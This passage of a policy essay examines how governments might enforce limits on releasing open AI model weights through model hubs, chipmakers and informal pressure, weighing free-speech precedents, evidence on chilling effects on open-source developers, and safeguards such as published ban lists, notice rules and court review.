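American officials who cannot lawfully censor something have sometimes pressed private companies to do it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution.

The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged them to consider the risks of doing business with gun groups. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that her agency would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring such groups. The justices ruled unanimously that these actions, if the allegations were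 true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten those companies with legal action to suppress the group's speech.

Whether an official's request to a company is persuasion or coercion depends on its wording, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentions consequences, and whether the company takes the request as a threat. A public advisory about a model's security would probably count as persuasion, while a private warning that a cloud company might face an investigation unless it dropped the model would look much more like coercion.

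A threat can work even if the company thinks the government is unlikely to carry it out. If a cloud company earns $50 from hosting a model and has $10 million in government contracts, it is better off removing the model if keeping it raises the chance of losing the contracts by more than 0.0005 percentage points.

The proposals on Chinese models show how pressure could partly replace a formal ban. A source familiar with the government's discussions described the approach to Axios as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, threats of trade listings and public pressure on American companies that used the models. Some of this is probably lawful. The government can generally choose what it buys, and the *Vullo* ruling, which protects speech, would help a developer only if a court treated publishing the weights as speech. The speech argument would be strongest for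 a satirical model like the singing Xi and weakest for one that officials restricted because it could attack computer networks.

Even a strong claim might not lead to a remedy. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, because they had not shown that the officials' pressure caused the removals. A developer whose model disappeared from a hub after a private phone call would have the same difficulty proving that official pressure caused the removal.

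### Nvidia and the remote off switch

A remote shut-off feature in chips would give whoever controlled it more direct power. Some American policymakers had suggested one by August 2025, when Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected the idea. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find and use any such feature. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government, which researchers found had security flaws. He said a shut-off feature differed from tools like remote wiping for lost phones because the owner chooses to use those.

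Nvidia had a commercial reason to object. Foreign customers are less likely to buy a chip that Washington can switch off, and China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged hidden access in its H20 chip. The security argument still holds, because many customers would depend on a few keys staying secret.

A shut-off feature would also be a crude way to enforce a release limit, because switching off a hospital's server to stop one banned model would stop everything else running on it. The location checks in the Chip Security Act are much milder, because they do not disable the chip.

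### Countries that depend on American companies

Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had counted 184 government-backed projects for this purpose by June 2026. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 37% disclose no foreign partner. Four-fifths of the rest, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the share may be higher because some do not disclose their chips.

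South Korea's A.X K1 shows how hard it is to avoid American suppliers. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained this 519-billion-parameter model from scratch, partly to reduce reliance on foreign models. It used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips and published the weights on Hugging Face. An American rule that worked through chipmakers and hubs could therefore affect both the training of the next version and the distribution of this one.

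Most countries with model projects cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so they adapt an existing open one. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found in earlier data that 43 of 50 government-backed language models had open weights or were due to have them. A narrow release limit would spare nearly all of these models, since they are far less capable than the leading ones. A broad or badly applied limit would leave an American company to decide whether a foreign government's model stayed on the main hub.

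Fear of being cut off is already changing what governments build. About 40% of their model projects now start from scratch, the highest share yet, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) attributes this to worries about losing access to foreign providers. These models are weaker but can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, which it does better than a Llama model.

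The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off two models made the worry more concrete. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that the order had "unnerved" executives, who feared it would undercut Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones, "at least on the margin". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open weights to control their own fate, according to Lawfare.

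Relying on Chinese models also creates dependence. Lawfare compares them to the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a country can keep running saved weights without the developer's help, though it would still depend on the developer for better versions.

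Beijing may also restrict the supply. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an interface. Foreigners could then use such a model on its developer's terms, but might not be able to run it themselves. According to Reuters reporting described by CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai earlier in the year about limiting overseas access, including by barring public release. If the United States and China both restricted open weights, countries without strong developers would lose their main alternatives at the same time.

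### Legal duties that could restrain the companies

Supporters of enforcement can reply that these companies already have this power. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan though no law required it to, and GitHub has restricted accounts to comply with American sanctions. A release limit could come with duties that make hosts more accountable than they are now.

This is a good reply to the complaint about arbitrary rules, but it understates what a law would change. When one hub removes a model voluntarily, other hubs can still host it. A law requiring all of them to remove it would take away that alternative, so the law should come with stronger protection for the people it affects.

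European law already gives users some protection against wrongful removals. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users at least six months to challenge a removal, free of charge, and may not leave the decision on a challenge entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform. But small companies are exempt from these duties, and a hub with fewer than ten employees would qualify. The Act's strictest duties, such as independent audits, begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. They suggest that future laws could set special standards for model hubs on complaints, fair procedure and transparency.

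Several duties would address the dangers more directly:

- **A public decision.** A government body, not the host, would decide which models the limit covers, under published criteria. The host would still have to identify copies, but it would no longer decide what counts as dangerous.
- **Equal treatment.** A cloud company would have to apply the same test to its own models as to open ones, and disclose any financial interest when it reported a competitor's model.
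- **Written requests.** Officials would have to put every removal request in writing and cite their legal authority, and the host would have to publish it, after a delay if security required one. Developers could then show a court who had asked for the removal, as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not.
- **Independent review.** The uploader, and anyone whose work depended on the model, could appeal to a court or tribunal with the power to order the model's return.

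Appeals would be hardest where the evidence is secret, because a developer cannot rebut evidence it is not allowed to see. The selection process under Executive Order 14409 is classified, for example, and publishing the details of a biological test could help an attacker. American courts already use judges and security-cleared lawyers to examine secret evidence in some national security cases, and a tribunal for AI models could do the same. It would also need its own technical experts, so that it did not have to rely on the agency that imposed the ban or on the developer's competitors.

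## Whether legal risk deters open-source developers

Developers who fear a fine or a lawsuit may drop a lawful project before uploading it, and a right to appeal a hub's removal decisions doesn't help in that case. Opponents of AI regulation often predict this chilling effect, but researchers have seldom measured it, and they have done so only for ordinary software, not AI models.

### Why a volunteer might give up lawful work

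Suppose a hobbyist wants to publish a fine-tuned model, and the pleasure and reputation she would get from it are worth $500 to her. The rule on dangerous models is vague, and she thinks there is a 1% chance it covers hers. If the fine is $100,000, her expected loss is $1,000, so she doesn't publish. A lawyer could probably tell her that the model is exempt, but a $3,000 opinion would cost six times what she would gain. A company that expected to earn $1 million from the same model would pay the lawyer and publish.

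As with a hub, raising the fine beyond what she owns adds little to the threat. Prison or deportation would still add to it.

A developer's decision depends on what she believes about the law, and she may overestimate or underestimate the risk. Many programmers never read a statute, and a rule they haven't heard of can't deter them. Others learn about a bill from campaigners who have reason to describe it in alarming terms, so warnings about a chilling effect may cause some of the deterrence they predict.

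Hosts have an incentive to remove doubtful models, and they can also close a developer's whole account. *In War and Peace* (Kula, 2022) describes how GitHub suspended Russian developers after the invasion of Ukraine. Every comment, bug report and pull request (a proposed change to someone's code) from a suspended account disappeared, including those in other people's projects. GitHub had given no warning, so the lead maintainer of two popular tools for Apple developers noticed only while writing release notes. GitHub later restored the material, but a developer who has seen this happen may avoid a borderline upload for fear of losing years of work.

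A drop in uploads after a new law would not prove a chilling effect, since some of the missing models may be the ones the law was meant to stop, and developers often abandon hobby projects anyway. A convincing study would compare developers affected by the law with similar developers who were not. It would count contributions such as new models and bug fixes rather than downloads, which measure only use. It would also separate people who were afraid to publish from people whose host had locked them out.

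### The predictions about SB 1047

California's SB 1047 prompted many of the best-known predictions about AI. In April 2024, Howard (2024), who developed a widely used AI training library, argued in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. He wrote that if creators are liable for that harm anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create such tools. He expected researchers to censor themselves for fear of triggering the bill by accident, and talented people to leave California.

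Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised more specific objections in a letter that August. The bill would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance", defined only as something less than certainty, that their models would not cause critical harm, and to identify tests that could provide this assurance for derivative models. The three organizations compared this to making the developer of a word processor promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, acknowledged that the bill banned no existing open model, but predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

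The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would not hurt open-source developers because it targeted huge models, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argues that commercial pressure leads companies to cut corners, and that the bill would hold developers responsible only if they failed to take reasonable care.

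Wiener was right about volunteers, at least under the final version of the bill. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune from a covered model, and volunteers don't spend that much. Lawmakers had also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" later in August, after the letter from Mozilla and the others.

The coalition's prediction is more plausible because it concerns large companies. A company like Meta might have stopped publishing its biggest models because it could not control what people did with versions derived from them. Volunteers would then have lost the models they build on, though they faced no legal risk themselves. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

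### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European law on the security of software and connected devices. In April 2023, a dozen open-source organizations signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They supported the law's aim but warned that, if implemented as written, it would have "a chilling effect on open source software development as a global endeavour". They said open-source code makes up over 70% of the software in European digital products, and complained that the EU was about to regulate it without consulting the people who write it.

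The EU changed the text before adopting it in October 2024. The final Act does not cover open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, or people who only contribute code to someone else's project. It also created a category, the open-source software steward, for organizations such as foundations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain security problems, but it is exempt from the Act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for a manufacturer.

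These changes addressed much of what could deter volunteers, so the letter's prediction about the earlier draft was never tested. The Act's main duties are due to apply from December 2027, so it is too early to say how the final version affects developers. But the episode shows that lawmakers can narrow a rule without exempting the companies that sell products containing open-source code.

### Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI

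In January 2025 US Senator Hawley proposed much harsher penalties. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025) would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Someone who deliberately downloaded a Chinese model could have faced up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*.

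The bill would also have banned Americans from doing AI research with Chinese universities or companies. An individual who broke this rule could have been fined up to $1 million and lost any federal grant. The bill would have added the offence to a list of crimes for which permanent residents can be deported.

In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2025) pointed out that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include all software. Chinese engineers have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, on which much of the world's AI software depends, so an American using either could count as importing Chinese technology. Publishing code could count as exporting it if a Chinese university downloaded a copy. A large company might be able to screen downloads, but a startup or independent researcher could not.

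The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was particularly worried about open development outside the largest technology companies, according to Neowin's *EFF responds to Republican bill that could jail citizens for downloading DeepSeek*.

These fears were reasonable given the bill's text, but LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill did not visibly deter developers from using Chinese models, since they went on to build tens of thousands of new models on Qwen. That is weak evidence of what the law would have done, because few people expected it to pass. Gupta and Reddie thought it unlikely to pass without heavy changes.

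### Cheng's argument about code that other code needs

The predictions so far concern penalties on developers or users. *Code as Content* (Cheng, 2025) instead considers what would happen if lawmakers made hosts such as GitHub liable for what users upload. Cheng argues that lawmakers design such rules for social media, where posts mostly don't depend on one another. If Facebook wrongly deletes a post, only that post is lost, but if GitHub wrongly deletes code, every program that relies on it may break. She cites an estimate that 96% of code bases contain open-source components.

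When a developer withdraws code, the damage can spread to many other projects. In 2016, a programmer quarrelled with npm, a site that distributes JavaScript code, after it gave the name of one of his packages to a company. He withdrew all his packages, including left-pad, which was 11 lines long. Software projects around the world failed to build until npm restored left-pad a few hours later.

Cheng also predicts a chilling effect. Sites like GitHub made it easy for beginners to find projects and learn from experienced programmers. If liability made such sites too expensive to run, she writes, developers might have to go back to email threads and obscure forums, where newcomers would struggle to find their projects. She doubts that hosts are the right party to hold liable, and cites the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which favoured placing liability on software publishers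 with market power and sparing the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product.

Her argument about dependence is stronger than her prediction about developers, which she supports with reasoning but no measurements. Even the dependence has limits. She explains that programmers' version-control systems keep full copies of a project on many machines, so programmers can restore it if the host's copy disappears. They still lose the shared place to coordinate and the automatic downloads, and that loss caused the trouble in 2016.

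Models can depend on other models too. An adapter, for example, needs its parent model. But a saved copy of the parent keeps working, whereas a program becomes steadily more dangerous to run once its components stop getting security fixes. Deleting a model may therefore do less lasting harm to existing users than deleting code, though new users lose about as much in both cases.

### What happened after two lawsuits over open-source software

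The most direct measurement comes from a lawsuit over Linux, the open-source operating system. In March 2003 the company SCO sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put code from Unix, an older system SCO said it owned, into Linux. *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software* compared related projects with a control group before and after the suit, using data from SourceForge, then a leading host for open-source projects.

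| Projects | Extra decline in user interest | Developer activity compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Technology similar to the disputed software | 15% | 45% less |
| Business software made for the disputed platform | 34% | 86% less |

The last figure means that for every 100 units of activity in the control group, the business projects had 14. The results were similar after a smaller company, FireStar, sued the Linux distributor Red Hat over a patent.

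This comes close to a true chilling effect, because these projects were related to the disputed software but were not themselves in dispute. SCO's claim failed in 2010, when a jury found that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights, so the work developers had neglected because of the claim was apparently lawful.

Some of the drop may have come from falling demand, since projects with fewer users get fewer bug reports. But activity fell much more than user interest, so lost users probably don't explain all of it. The figures cover only the months after each suit was filed, and Linux later thrived. The suits were also about who owned code, and a rule about dangerous models might deter different people.

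### Iranian developers on GitHub

In July 2019 GitHub restricted users in Iran, Syria, Cuba and Crimea because of US sanctions. It mainly cut off private projects and paid services, and public projects stayed open. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a US government licence to offer Iranians its full service again.

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) compares how fast users' yearly activity grew in these four places and in Greece, Hong Kong, Kenya and Russia, which GitHub had not restricted. It uses 156,493 user profiles. The table shows average growth for Iran and the four unrestricted places.

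| Place | Users | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 26,333 | 152% | 260% | 108 |
| Greece | 17,047 | 190% | 349% | 159 |
| Hong Kong | 14,441 | 216% | 377% | 161 |
| Kenya | 17,409 | 341% | 509% | 168 |
| Russia | 77,896 | 267% | 439% | 172 |

Iranian activity kept growing under the restrictions. Its growth sped up by fewer percentage points than anywhere else in the table, which could mean that the restrictions held it back. But in relative terms Iran's growth rate rose by 71%, which was in the middle of the five places in the table. The averages are also erratic. In Crimea, which had only 200 users in the data, growth went from 3% to 625% and then down to 22% in three years.

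Fan and colleagues then followed 5,743 Iranians, leaving out anyone who had registered after 2019. Of these, 1,947 (about 34%) stopped contributing during the restrictions. Almost 96% of the people who stopped returned once GitHub lifted the restrictions.

That return rate is close to meaningless, because the researchers had removed every user with no contributions in 2022, including anyone who left GitHub in 2019 and never came back. If there were 1,000 such people, the share who stopped would be 44%, and only about 63% of those would have returned. Some people would have stopped anyway, and Fan and colleagues give no equivalent figure for Greece or Kenya.

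The study also provides little evidence about whether fear made developers stop, because GitHub withdrew services from these users and many of those who stopped may have lost the tools they needed. At least 3,748 of the 5,743 developers kept contributing despite the restrictions, though the researchers could not tell how. Some may have got around the restrictions, while others may have needed only the public projects that remained open.

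### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is open-source software that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't match withdrawals to deposits. It runs on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. The US Treasury sanctioned it on August 8, 2022, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

GitHub took down the main copy of the code and its primary developers' accounts, according to EFF. It was unclear whether the sanctions listing covered the code itself, so GitHub's reaction resembles a hub's response to a vague release limit. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had used the code in his classes, and EFF, which represented him, told a court that the removal hindered his teaching.

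In September the Treasury said that Americans could copy Tornado Cash's code, post it online and teach it, "absent additional facts". Fight for the Future welcomed the statement in *Treasury's Tornado Cash clarifications aren't good enough* (2022) but considered it inadequate to protect the right to publish code. GitHub then restored the code, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*, so people could read and copy it again but could not contribute changes there. A count of contributions to that copy therefore can't show whether developers were afraid.

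Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, measured use of the software, not contributions to it. They examined every deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains up to June 2025. Before the sanctions, Ethereum, the largest of the three, averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three had fallen by more than 90%, and so had the number of new users.

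The Treasury removed the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it lacked the power to sanction this kind of software. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a limited recovery in their summary, but their detailed results show no visible rebound in the next three months.

The drop was sudden and came in August 2022, so the sanctions probably caused most of it, although the researchers had no similar unsanctioned service for comparison. Much of the drop was ordinary compliance, since the sanctions forbade Americans to use Tornado Cash. Intermediaries also reduced use. Major wallet programs blocked the software's website or displayed warnings, and some companies that relay transactions to the blockchains refused its traffic.

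Tornado Cash also differs from a model because its users rely on each other for anonymity. Each user who leaves makes the rest easier to identify, which gives them a reason to leave too. A model works just as well if everyone else deletes it, so Tornado Cash's 90% fall is a poor guide to what would happen after a hub removed a model.

Developers did have reason to be afraid. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the software's creators, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In 2025 a US jury convicted another creator, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors accused both men of running a service that criminals used, not just of posting code, but a hobbyist reading the headlines might not notice the difference.

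### Open releases since Europe's AI rules began

Hugging Face added models slightly faster after the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. If the duties had badly frightened open developers, the number of new models should have dropped. The site grew from 1 million models in September 2024 to 1.8 million by July 2025, or roughly 80,000 a month. It then grew to nearly 3.3 million by late November 2026, or roughly 90,000 a month.

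Prominent releases continued too. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models three days after the duties began. Switzerland's Apertus followed in September, and the French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December.

Uploads did not collapse, but a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. They cover the whole world, and uploads might have grown faster without the Act. The Act also requires little of most open developers. It exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who fine-tunes another developer's model normally takes on duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before August 2026. Detecting a smaller effect would require comparing European developers just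 above and below the Act's thresholds, and no study appears to have done so.

### Moving abroad instead of stopping

Howard's prediction that talent would leave California is different from his prediction that researchers would censor themselves. Suppose 100 Californians publish open models, and 20 of them stop doing so in California after a new state law. If 15 of the 20 continue publishing from Texas or France, California has lost 20 developers, but only 5 have stopped altogether. A study that counted only Californian releases would overstate the loss to openness fourfold.

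The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open design for computer chips, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. The US government had not restricted the design. The United States lost some influence through the move, but work on the design continued and it remained available to the public.

A developer can also exclude a region without relocating. In 2024 Meta, which had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU, but kept them available to everyone else.

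Supporters of a release limit have even more reason than its critics to dislike relocation, because the model is still released, but beyond the reach of the law. Enforcing the limit through a hub makes moving less useful, since a developer in Paris who uploads to an American site still has to follow that site's rules, but the developer may switch to a hub outside the United States. None of the studies above could have detected such a switch. Fan and colleagues looked only at GitHub, and Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see where users of Tornado Cash went.

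### Why surveys and open letters are weak evidence

Surveys asking developers whether a law would deter them are usually run by groups with an interest in the answer, and the results can overstate the effect. Suppose a trade association opposed to a bill surveys its 1,000 members. The 100 most worried reply, and 60 of them say they would stop publishing. The association can report that 60% of respondents would stop, even if only 6% of its members would. Some respondents may also say they would stop when they wouldn't, because saying so is easy and may help defeat the bill, while stopping would mean giving up work they enjoy or live on.

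Signers of open letters also have a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face, whose business depends on people uploading models, signed the one about SB 1047. The letter's warning about vague wording was still useful because readers can check it against the bill, unlike a forecast of how many developers will quit.

Independent experts also use the phrase "chilling effect" loosely. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University as saying that President Trump's erratic approach to AI regulation "has a chilling effect on the industry". Bresnick may be right, but he gave no figures, and he considered price a bigger reason for companies to choose Chinese models.

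Hugging Face could provide much better evidence from its records of when each account uploads. It could check whether small developers covered by a new rule publish less afterwards than those just outside it. If it shared the data with independent researchers, they could follow the same developers to other hubs and see who had stopped publishing and who had only moved.

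## Rules that would lower the costs, and what they give up

Lawmakers who want hosts to enforce a release limit can tell them exactly which files to remove, hold them liable only after a complaint, exempt researchers, or make the government prove its case in court. Each choice protects some lawful work, but nearly all leave some dangerous models online longer.

### A public list of banned files

In the simplest design, a government agency tests models and publishes a list of the ones it bans, with the hash of each file. A host must remove the listed files and faces no liability for anything else. This ends most of the guesswork that leads hosts to delete doubtful models. Even a $1 million penalty gives a hub no reason to remove an unlisted model. A hobbyist can also check the list for free instead of paying a lawyer.

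The design gives up a lot of enforcement, since changing one number in a file changes its hash. The agency would have to keep adding altered copies to its list. If people upload ten a day and the agency takes three days to list each one, about 30 unlisted copies will be online at any time. Listing them within half a day would cut that to five. Small models would still spread, because people can download them in minutes, while Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

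A legislature could narrow the gap by also requiring hosts to remove renamed, compressed or lightly fine-tuned copies. Hosts would then again have to guess which copies the rule covered, unless they could ask the agency about a doubtful copy and could not be held liable while they waited for an answer.

Attackers can also use a public list to learn which models are worth finding. Child-protection groups keep their lists of abusive images and web pages private, so outsiders can't check them for mistakes. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, put a Wikipedia article about a 1976 rock album on its blocklist because of the album's cover. Many British readers lost access to the article for four days, until the foundation reversed its decision. A mistake about an obscure page could have lasted much longer. An AI agency could compromise by publishing the list but keeping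 the details of its tests secret.

### Liability only after notice

If hosts become liable only after receiving a complaint, they don't need to remove models as a precaution, but they will be quick to grant complaints. A careful law would therefore restrict who can complain. It could accept notices only from a public agency, which would have to identify the exact file and the legal ground for removing it. Companies could send the agency tips about a competitor's model but could not trigger a removal themselves.

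The uploader could answer with a counter-notice. Under American copyright law, the host must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. That default is risky for dangerous weights because nobody can undo a mistaken restoration, which is worse than wrongly keeping a file offline for a few weeks. For a model that the agency considers catastrophic, the law could keep the file offline during the dispute but require the agency to go to court within 14 days.

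A shorter removal deadline does nothing about copies made before the agency notices a model. If people download a model 1,000 times a day and the agency notices it after five days, 5,000 copies exist before the host receives notice. A 48-hour deadline would let the total reach 7,000, and a 14-day deadline would let it reach 19,000. The host could also suspend downloads within hours, which would hold the total close to 5,000, and then take longer to investigate and decide whether to delete the model.

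### Exemptions for research and non-commercial hosting

A research exemption would let approved institutions keep and exchange banned weights. It would protect the few studies that need both a very capable model and its weights, without making researchers rely on a developer's access programme. In *Policy Approaches*, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes a related option called structured access, in which rules determine who may run a restricted model, fine-tune it or build it into other software.

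Exempting researchers would risk a leak. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on 4chan. If 50 laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With five laboratories it is about 5%. An exemption for the most dangerous models would therefore have to be very narrow or require researchers to work in a secure facility.

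An exemption for non-commercial hosts would help volunteers and universities that run small model archives and cannot afford lawyers. It would also give users an alternative to the largest hub. But a copy on a non-commercial site is just as useful to an attacker as one on a commercial site, and a complete exemption would let non-commercial sites legally host every banned model. A partial exemption would weaken enforcement much less. It could free small hosts from scanning uploads and writing reports, but still require them to remove a specific file when the agency sends a notice.

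### Prompt court review

Ronald Freedman ran a cinema in Baltimore and objected to a Maryland law that made him get a licence from a board of censors before he showed any film. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Justice Brennan, who had also written the opinion about the Los Angeles bookseller, did not forbid states to license films, but he required three safeguards:

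- The censor, not the exhibitor, has to go to court and prove that the film is one the state may ban.
- Until a court rules, the censor can hold up the film only for a short, fixed period.
- The court has to decide promptly.

Maryland had left it to the exhibitor to sue and had set no deadline for the courts. In an earlier case, a distributor took six months to win approval on appeal. Brennan thought the courts had to be involved because "the censor's business is to censor", so a board may care less about free expression than a judge does. In 1971 the Court set time limits for cases in which customs officers seize allegedly obscene material, allowing 14 days to start a case and 60 more to finish it. If the government suspended a harmless model under those limits, its developer would wait at most 74 days for a court to rule.

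Requiring the government to sue is especially useful when an intermediary removes the material, because hosts seldom go to court to defend someone else's material, as the internet providers in Pennsylvania showed.

It is less clear whether the Constitution requires these safeguards for model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sharing weights regulates what they do, not what they express. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models are a form of "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. On that view, courts would have to apply strict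 scrutiny, their most demanding test.

The closest precedent is unsettled too. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge struck down the licensing scheme for lacking the *Freedman* safeguards, and an appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court could consider them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the case is therefore not binding, and that the appeals panel did not extend its reasoning to code that only a machine reads. They expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and they think a system of government approval before release would probably survive even if weights counted as speech.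 By contrast, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

Ben Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This makes sense for a legislature that wants its law to last, because without the protections a court might strike the law down years later, after it had led hosts to delete models. The protections would also be useful if weights were not speech, since hosts would have the same incentive to remove too much.

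The June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these protections, and it stayed in force for 18 days without the government having to justify it to a judge. Under a 14-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to file a case by June 26.

Court review weakens enforcement somewhat. A judge may wrongly clear a dangerous model, and the agency may decide not to bring a case that would require it to reveal secret evidence. Review also takes staff. If preparing a case takes 500 hours, an agency with 20 full-time lawyers and scientists could bring about 80 a year. That is plenty for a narrow limit on base models but too few to try each of a popular model's 500 derivatives separately, so one ruling would have to cover close copies too.

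### Published removal statistics

Hosts could publish a record of each removal, listing the model, the requester, the legal ground, the date and the result of any appeal. Larger platforms in the European Union already send the reasons for their removals to a public database. Publishing these records would make it harder for a cloud company to favour its own products or for an official to apply pressure in private. Developers could also use them to see how hosts interpret a vague rule.

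Publishing the records would barely weaken enforcement, because hosts can delay or mask entries that would point people to a dangerous model. But simple totals are easy to misread. A hub that reverses only 1% of its removals may be very accurate, or its users may seldom appeal. Independent auditors could instead check a random sample of removals. If they found 40 mistakes in 400 removals, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%.

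Random audits are much worse at measuring how many dangerous models a hub misses. If one model in 2,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 400 that the hub left online will usually contain none. The published figures would therefore show overblocking much more clearly than missed models, which could make enforcement look worse than it is.

### An expiry date for each ban

Pennsylvania's internet providers kept blocking sites after the sites had closed. An expiry date would prevent this for AI models by ending each ban after, for example, two years unless the agency renewed it with new evidence. Researchers and startups would then regain access to models that were no longer unusually dangerous.

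The right period depends on how quickly defences improve. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as companies use similar models to find and patch the same flaws, so two years may be enough. A model that helps someone make a virus stays dangerous until people have vaccines or other protection, which could take much longer.

The agency should not let a ban lapse just because a model is old. If the release limit has worked, there may be no other open model with the same ability, so lifting the ban could add almost as much danger as the original release would have. Expiry dates also do not guarantee careful review. Congress has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers that were due to expire.

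### Britain's ban on tools for generating child abuse images

Britain has legislated directly against a type of AI model. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence in England and Wales concerning "child sexual abuse image-generators". Announcing the plan in February 2025, the government said that anyone who possessed, created or distributed an AI tool designed to generate such images could face up to five years in prison. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), an announcement from DSIT, the British technology ministry, reported that the Internet Watch Foundation had found 92 images depicting children under three in 2025, up from 5 the year before.

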